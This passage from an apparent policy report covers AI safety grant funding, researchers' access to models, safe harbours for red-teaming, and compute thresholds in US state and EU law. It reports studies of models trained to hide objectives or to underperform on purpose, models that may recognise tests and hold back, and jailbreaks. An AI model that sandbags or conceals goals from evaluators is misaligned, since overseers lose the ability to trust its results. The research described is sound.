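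AI safety has no comparable body of studies, and the medical results don't transfer directly. A drug company that sponsors a trial is paying for a test of its own product. In the Alignment Project, donors pool their money, a government institute runs the selection, and much of the work is too theoretical to help or hurt any one company. Funding should therefore affect individual findings less than it does in drug trials.

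Donors can still affect which questions researchers ask. If corporate donors support only work that is unlikely to embarrass them and governments match their gifts, public money will follow the donors' priorities even if no one interferes with individual grants. Governments can remedy this by spending tax money first on the questions developers would rather avoid.

Industry money can support research with unwelcome results if the institution is strong enough. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. For decades, its core budget came in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees the research, another reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they favor. When critics attacked a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early death, the institute commissioned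 independent analysts to examine the original data, and they confirmed the main findings in 2000. An AI fund could copy the separate committees and the duty to publish, but it would also need developers to commit their money for several years so they could not withdraw it after an unfavorable result.

### When another way of buying research fits better

Competitive grants are a poor way to buy research that depends on confidential access or has to continue for years. A government institute can do that work itself. AISI, for example, tests the hacking skills of models whose weights are public. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring such a trend requires the same people to run comparable tests repeatedly, which a six-month grant cannot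 support. The risk of relying on a government institute is political control, as when the White House stopped CAISI's staff from publishing.

A directed programme suits a specific technical idea that needs several teams, because a programme director can choose teams whose work has to fit together. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to learn whether mathematical proof could provide measurable guarantees about what an AI system will do. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, proving that software meets a precise specification. An open call would be unlikely to attract such a well-matched group. But if the central idea is wrong, much of the research built around it loses its purpose at once, so a government should be wary of putting most of its grant money into one such programme.

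Open grants to universities are better for basic questions where nobody knows which approach will work, and they also train students. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried this in 2023 with a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, paid for half of it. NSF set application deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and none after that. Professors can't plan five-year doctoral positions around a programme that takes applications for only two years. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later proposed a safety research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with NSF in a supporting role.

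Canada's AI safety institute runs government-directed projects through the National Research Council and leaves CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to fund projects that academics propose. CIFAR's first "catalyst" grants were worth about C$100,000 for a year, close to the bottom of the Alignment Project's range. Grants of that size suit early ideas, and a funder can accept it if many of them fail.

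Prizes work best when the organiser can state the goal exactly and score the entries. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, the organisers planted known flaws in software and ranked competing AI systems on how well they found and repaired them. A scoring rule for whether a model is honest is much harder to write. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to get a model to reveal the information it holds, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The prizes attracted new ideas, but none solved the problem. Large prizes also exclude small teams more than payment in arrears does, because losers never recover their costs.

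Industry-backed funds can move quickly, and the people who run them know what developers would find useful. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered it until the forum took over in 2025. A fund run by the developers' own association is a reasonable source of money for better testing methods, but it should not be the main one for judging whether those developers keep their promises, however fair its staff are.

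### Finding out whether the grants worked

AISI requires regular progress reports and a final report, and its staff check the final report against the results the team promised. AISI can then judge whether the team delivered, but not whether the grant made a difference, because a good team might have done the same work with someone else's money. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to its *Grants*, but the Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test.

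A better method is to compare the winners with applicants who nearly won. In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years. One likely reason is that many of the unsuccessful applicants found other funding. AISI could make a similar comparison by asking its 41 unsuccessful shortlisted teams each year what they had worked on and who paid for it. With about 100 teams in total, the comparison would reveal a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

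The comparison would be cleaner if the closest cases were decided at random. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery since 2022 to choose among small-grant applications that reviewers judge good enough. A safety fund could do the same for proposals near the cut-off and still fund the strongest on merit. It would lose little by doing so, because reviewers are not very good at ranking proposals of similar quality.

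The number of papers published is a weak measure of success for safety research. It is more useful to ask whether another team could reproduce the result, whether a developer or regulator changed a decision because of it, and whether the researchers stayed in the field. Even these measures can mislead. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance. If developers adopt the method because it saves them money, that is little evidence that it improves safety. AISI should agree in advance what evidence of better control it expects, and record any gain in general ability separately.

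There is little to judge so far. When AISI updated the Alignment Project's home page in August 2026, it gave the number of projects and the money awarded but no findings. Its earlier Systemic Safety Grants funded 20 projects on risks to services such as healthcare and energy, and AISI described them on its grants page only as under way. The shortest Alignment Project grants last four to six months and should produce the first final reports. DSIT's contract gives it the right to publish what its grantees produce, so it could release those reports, including any from projects that failed.

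## Giving independent researchers access to models and computing power

A grant pays for a researcher's time, but it doesn't give her a model to study. Suppose she wants to know whether a new model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. She buys a subscription, asks the question and gets a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge, the developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model. The model may also have recognised a test and held back. The refusal looks the same in every case, so she can't determine how dangerous the model is through the subscription alone.

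### What each level of access can answer

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code and the company's own test results.

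| What the researcher gets | Question she can answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Does the released product misbehave when prompted in these ways? | Whether another prompt would have worked |
| A version without refusal training or filters | How much dangerous help can the model give when nothing blocks it? | Whether the model is holding back |
| Word probabilities, some activations, and further training on her own data | How likely is a rare failure, and does training bring out a hidden ability? | Which internal process is responsible |
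| Weights, activations and gradients | What happens inside the model when it misbehaves, and can an optimised attack trigger it? | How the model came to be that way |
| Training data, usage logs and internal test results | Where did the fault come from, and did the developer know? | How the model responds to inputs nobody has tried |

Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count further training on a researcher's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract or statute should therefore list the exact permissions. It should also require the developer to keep the same version of the model available so that researchers can repeat experiments.

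### What deeper access has revealed

Casper and colleagues argued that testing a model through an interface can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to users' opinions. A tester could collect hundreds of conversations in which liberals and conservatives got the same answers and still miss a prompt that would get them different ones. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence, though how strong would depend on how well the tester had looked.

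Their paper reviewed existing techniques and did not compare testers with different access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made that comparison in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

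In another 2025 study, Zora Che and colleagues tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo the best of these methods. A researcher who could only question such a model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Deeper access doesn't always help. In December 2025, AISI researchers reported on an exercise in which one group trained some models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. The second group couldn't do so reliably, even when they examined the models' internals. Training on a single correct example recovered the hidden ability, but sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

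There is also a good argument for starting with access through the interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A finding about a model's activations still has to be connected to something the model does. For a question about the released product, such as whether it gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the interface may be all a researcher needs.

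In practice, few outsiders get more than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access is still at the developer's discretion and is "highly limited" for internals, training data and internal results. Even invited evaluators get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for large jumps in ability.

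Many academics study models with public weights instead. This approach works well for developing methods, but a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one with different training and filters.

### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

Researchers can't use even the public interface freely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven AI companies and found that their terms of service prohibited much of the testing that reveals safety flaws, such as jailbreaking. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. These reports come from people who persisted with their research, so they don't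 show how many others gave up.

American law adds to the risk. A company could sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that this policy creates no enforceable right. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

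Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly, leaving other people's data alone and keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work, and it would offer an independent appeal against mistaken suspensions. The company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. Neither promise would give researchers deeper access or protect them from criminal charges.

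In 2025, many of the same researchers published a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They called for standard report forms, company disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects. Jailbreaks often carry over between models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

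Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that choose to participate promise to take no legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year.

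The EU's code of practice goes furthest. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. The companies may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the code lets each company set the criteria for admitting evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

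*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten US state measures, including the laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, as they stood in August 2026. None of them protects independent testing, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a safe harbour, but the guidance is voluntary.

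The same review infers that disclosure laws could make research harder, because a developer that has to explain how it prevents cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that resembles one. Companies were already blocking legitimate work without such a law. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff switched to an open-weight model. Legislators could reduce the risk by stating in the law that it doesn't require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems a researcher has permission to test.

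Filters also make mistakes that only an appeal can correct. In October 2026, a security researcher said OpenAI had closed his account after he investigated a Samsung television. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* notes that by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban. An OpenAI engineer said such blocks were largely accidental, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*.

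### Public computing power

Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can't have their accounts closed, but they need their own computing power. The average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000 is worth $603,000 at $1.34 to the pound. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a widely rented AI chip, the whole grant would pay for 201,000 chip-hours, or 23 chips running for a year. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 0.3 per cent of the threshold in California's law, so the grant could not pay for training anything close to a frontier model.

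A team that spent a third of the grant on computing and most of the rest on salaries could still rent an eight-chip server for about 350 days, enough to retrain and test an existing mid-sized model many times. The largest open models cost more to study. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, more than the server's 640 gigabytes of memory. The team would need two servers, and the money would last less than six months.

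Publicly provided computing power would let a research team spend more of its grant on people. AISI can combine cash with cloud computing credits and specialist advice, and it decides the mix case by case. This flexibility is useful because some teams, such as those working on mathematical proofs, may need very little computing power.

The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that it links researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft and is becoming permanent after facing expiry in January 2026. The pilot had served more than 400 research teams by 2025, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations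 Center*.

In September 2026 the foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run NAIRR's operations centre (Bruch, 2026). According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers management and coordination, not research or equipment. NAIRR therefore still needs agencies and companies to supply the computing power, including companies whose models its users may want to criticise. Safety researchers also have to compete for computing time with those in fields such as agriculture and drug discovery.

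California's CalCompute cluster is much further from being usable. It would offer free or cheap computing to academics and startups, according to Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance*. But SB 53's consortium would only design the cluster, and the law establishes the consortium only "upon appropriation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The consortium's report, covering costs, funding, governance and rules for use, is due by 1 January 2027. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says on its undated website that the state cannot appoint the consortium's 14 members until legislators provide the money. Another group has appealed for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, so that it can write the report instead. Even if the consortium is funded and produces a plan, legislators would still have to pay for the machines.

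### Access as a favour or as a right

Researchers who want to study a closed model need its developer's cooperation, however much computing power they have. Most depend on company access programmes. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get access, while those without connections may never hear back. They suggest letting universities or NAIRR decide who qualifies. Each institution would hold its own access keys and answer for any misuse by the researchers it approved.

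A company that gives researchers access voluntarily can also restrict or withdraw it, as Meta has done with its social media platforms. Meta worked with outside academics on a large study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta controlled so much of what the academics could do. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists had used to track how posts spread.

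Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object and must propose an alternative if it does. It can object only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. A separate provision covers data that is already public, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

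Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers no general right to examine AI models, but lawmakers could copy its procedure. A public body would choose the researchers, and the developer would have to justify any refusal by a deadline. A platform can hand over a dataset, but an AI developer should keep its model weights on its own servers and let researchers run tests there. The procedure requires researchers to belong to a research organisation, so lawmakers would also have to decide whether to admit independent researchers.

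A right for researchers to access models would not bind the government. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that the company withdrew both from all customers. A research team studying either model would have immediately lost access, regardless of its agreement with Anthropic.

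Developers' strongest objection to wider access is security. A version of a model without safeguards would help a malicious researcher as readily as an honest one, and even limited information about a model's internals can reveal its design. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a full layer from each of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20. Casper and colleagues propose letting researchers run tests remotely without copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They concede that nobody has built a remote system that is both flexible and secure enough. On-site work by a few vetted people is therefore more realistic for the most dangerous models, though it excludes researchers who can't travel.

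The trade-secret objection is weaker, because researchers rarely need to know everything about how a model was made. Someone studying biological risk might only need to know what share of the training data concerned pathogens and how much of it got past the developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues treat such figures as an intermediate level of access, more than a list of excluded topics but less than permission to search the data. Developers also accept a larger risk whenever an employee with years of detailed knowledge leaves for a competitor.

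Usage logs raise serious privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Casper and colleagues describe a method that could limit the exposure. A researcher writes and tests her analysis on artificial data, and the developer then runs it on the real logs. If the developer returns only totals, and removes any that describe very few people, the researcher could learn how often users attempt a certain kind of misuse without reading any conversations. She would still have to trust the developer to run her code on the complete logs.

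## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Legislators who want to require developers to disclose more than they volunteer must first decide which developers the law covers. Many companies train AI models, and most of those models could not help anyone build a weapon or take down a power grid. California, New York and Illinois try to identify the models that might, based on the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trained it.

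### What the two tests stand in for

Training compute can stand in for capability because models trained with more of it usually do better across a wide range of tasks. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only later. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but that it should not determine which safeguards they need.

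Revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes a few basic duties on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. Only large frontier developers, defined by their revenue, have the more expensive duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large. A small laboratory in which the giant holds a minority stake without control does not.

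The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced this spending test with California's test. The Illinois act has the same revenue test and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the same compute threshold. National Law Review reports that the governor signed it in July 2026.

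| Law | Compute test for the model | Revenue test for the full duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
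| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | August 2025 |

The lower EU figure comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, which also require that the model can generate language, images or video. The higher figure is in the act. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, but developers have no such option under the American thresholds.

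### Working out a model's compute

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model is trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their weights for each token.

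For a model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, because its training compute is well above 10^25 FLOP. The three state laws would not apply to it, because that compute is only about a third of the American threshold.

Reinforcement learning can push a larger model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then has the model attempt large numbers of problems and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to learn from, or 3.2 × 10^12 in all. Seven trillion tokens of attempts add another 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total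 to 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Developers use reinforcement learning at this scale. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training.

All three state laws count this later work. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, and California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. Smaller updates to one model therefore add up over the years. The preamble to the EU act also counts methods meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

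The state laws don't specify whether generating the attempts counts as part of reinforcement learning. If only the learning step counts, the company in the example has used 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and would not be covered. Counting both steps is the more natural reading, since the model can't learn from attempts it hasn't made, but a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the narrower one. New York could settle the question by regulation, because the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets a new state office, DIGIT, write rules to implement the law.

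### Models that escape the compute test

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do below both thresholds. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and 3 per cent of the American one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

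Such models will become more common if training keeps getting more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP about 27 months earlier. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, could be matched this way around the end of 2027.

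The estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' plausible range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, means the tenfold fall could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which implies a tenfold fall in about 20 months. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A threshold may therefore become outdated at a different rate for a small developer than for a large one.

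A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, as computing gets cheaper and training runs get bigger. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the frontier. The law could require reports on mediocre models while missing models trained with less compute that have the capabilities that worried legislators in 2025.

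There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that more efficient training also helps the richest developers, who use the savings to build better models. Those developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so their disclosures can serve as a warning of what cheaper models will soon do. But a regulator can't tell from those disclosures whether the companies that follow have adequate safeguards.

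Distillation makes it easier to follow leading developers. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The state definitions don't mention the teacher's compute. New York's 2025 bill would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power, but the amended law has no such provision. Even a large frontier developer can release a distilled version of its own best model without a transparency report if training that version took less than 10^26 FLOP.

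A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model may not be covered. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses a little more compute to remove its safeguards. The modified model is still above the threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so the startup probably isn't one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, which is far more than removing safeguards takes.

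Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers a question. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute. A customer with a large budget can therefore bring out abilities that the developer never saw in cheaper tests, without changing the model's training compute.

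### Companies without revenue and models without a release

A company doesn't need revenue to train a frontier model. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier for research grants, a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $208 million. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It could have paid for several such runs and still not have counted as a large frontier developer. It is not publicly known whether it has trained a model of that size.

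When it released a model, a company in that position would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not have to publish an account of severe risks. It would have to report critical safety incidents, although in both California and New York the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, a startup whose sales rose sharply in February 2027 would not face the full duties until January 2028.

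The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". New York's abandoned spending test would have closed part of this gap in coverage, because it was based on what a company spent on training, whether or not the company had customers.

The state laws apply to a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take above the threshold, even if it keeps the model secret. But a transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer places a model on the European market, so they may not apply at all to a model used only inside the company.

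Outsiders also have trouble checking who is above the threshold. California and New York do not require transparency reports to include a model's training compute, and most leading developers no longer publish it. Groups such as Epoch AI estimate it from reports about chips and training times. A regulator with access to a data centre's records could estimate it much more accurately. For example, at the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips working on one model would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

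National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. A legislature could require every developer above 10^25 FLOP to file such a memorandum confidentially. This would require little extra work, since the company has to do the calculation anyway, and the regulator would learn about companies approaching the threshold. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded or will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

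### Other ways to decide who is covered

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify. Any change to the definitions would still need a new law. In the EU, the European Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the change.

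A capability trigger would apply the law to any model that can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. This targets the risk directly and would cover efficient and distilled models. But a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply to its model, and even a small company would have to pay for difficult tests to find out. The result would also depend on how hard the testers tried, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law would have reason to put little effort into testing. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who criticised fixed compute thresholds in 2024, recommended combining compute with other measures of risk.

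In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested that legislators regulate companies instead of models, for example those that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded company with no revenue, including any models it doesn't release, but would miss a developer that cheaply copied a leader's methods. It would also require rules on what counts as AI research, because a carmaker developing self-driving software might spend $1 billion without training a general-purpose model.

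The last option is to let a regulator designate models or companies case by case. The European Commission can already do this for models below 10^25 FLOP. It considers factors such as test results, the model's size and how many people use it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model it has missed. Designation is flexible, but it gives officials more discretion and companies more to argue about in court. In April 2023, the Commission designated the online retailer Zalando as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. Zalando sued, and the EU's General Court took until September 2025 to rule in the Commission's favour, which could be long enough for a frontier model to become obsolete.

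The best arrangement probably combines a numerical threshold with a regulator's judgement. Compute or research spending could determine which companies have to register and file their calculations, because companies can check those numbers in advance. A regulator could then extend the full duties to a company below the usual threshold if evidence showed that its model was unusually capable. The duties would apply during any appeal. This would cover a model like R1 without making every small developer run tests for biological weapons, but the regulator would need enough technical staff to recognise such a model.

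### New York's exemptions and its register

New York's law has two limits that California's lacks. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint beyond the state.

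New York's law can apply to a company wherever it is headquartered. A San Francisco developer that sells a Manhattan bank access to its model is covered, but a model used only by the developer's staff in California probably isn't. Open models are harder to classify. If a New Yorker downloads one and runs it at home, the model is arguably operating in the state, even if its developer has no office or customers there.

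Few universities would need the university exemption, because few could spend $208 million on one training run. Without it, Columbia or New York University could count as a large frontier developer if it spent that much, since each takes in several billion dollars a year. The exemption doesn't cover universities in other states, or commercial work by those in New York. The amending bill also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions, and doesn't limit that exemption to academic research.

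Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, part of New York's Department of Financial Services. *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires them to give their business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and to renew the filing at least every two years. The developers also share the cost of running the programme, and DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois will require similar registration from January 2027.

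DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies must register by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. That is a safe inference from their size, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. As of early December, no developer appears to have announced its registration, and DIGIT has no duty to publish the list of registered developers until the law takes effect on 1 January.

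The list will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. It doesn't have to show which of their models are above the threshold or how much compute they used. A company that estimates its largest training run used 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP can stay off the list without filing the calculation with anyone.

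## Writing what developers must publish

A company that meets these definitions must publish certain documents on its website. The law's drafters have to decide how specific those documents must be, when the company must publish them and what it may leave out. Current laws set out the topics carefully but rarely specify how much a company must write about each one, so one company can disclose far more than another while both comply.

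| Document | Law | Start date | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Public |
| Training data documentation | California, AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Public |
| Safety framework | California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public, with redactions |
| Safety framework | New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Public, with redactions |
| Safety framework | Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Public, with redactions |
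| Transparency report | California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Public, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Confidential |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Confidential |
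| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Confidential |

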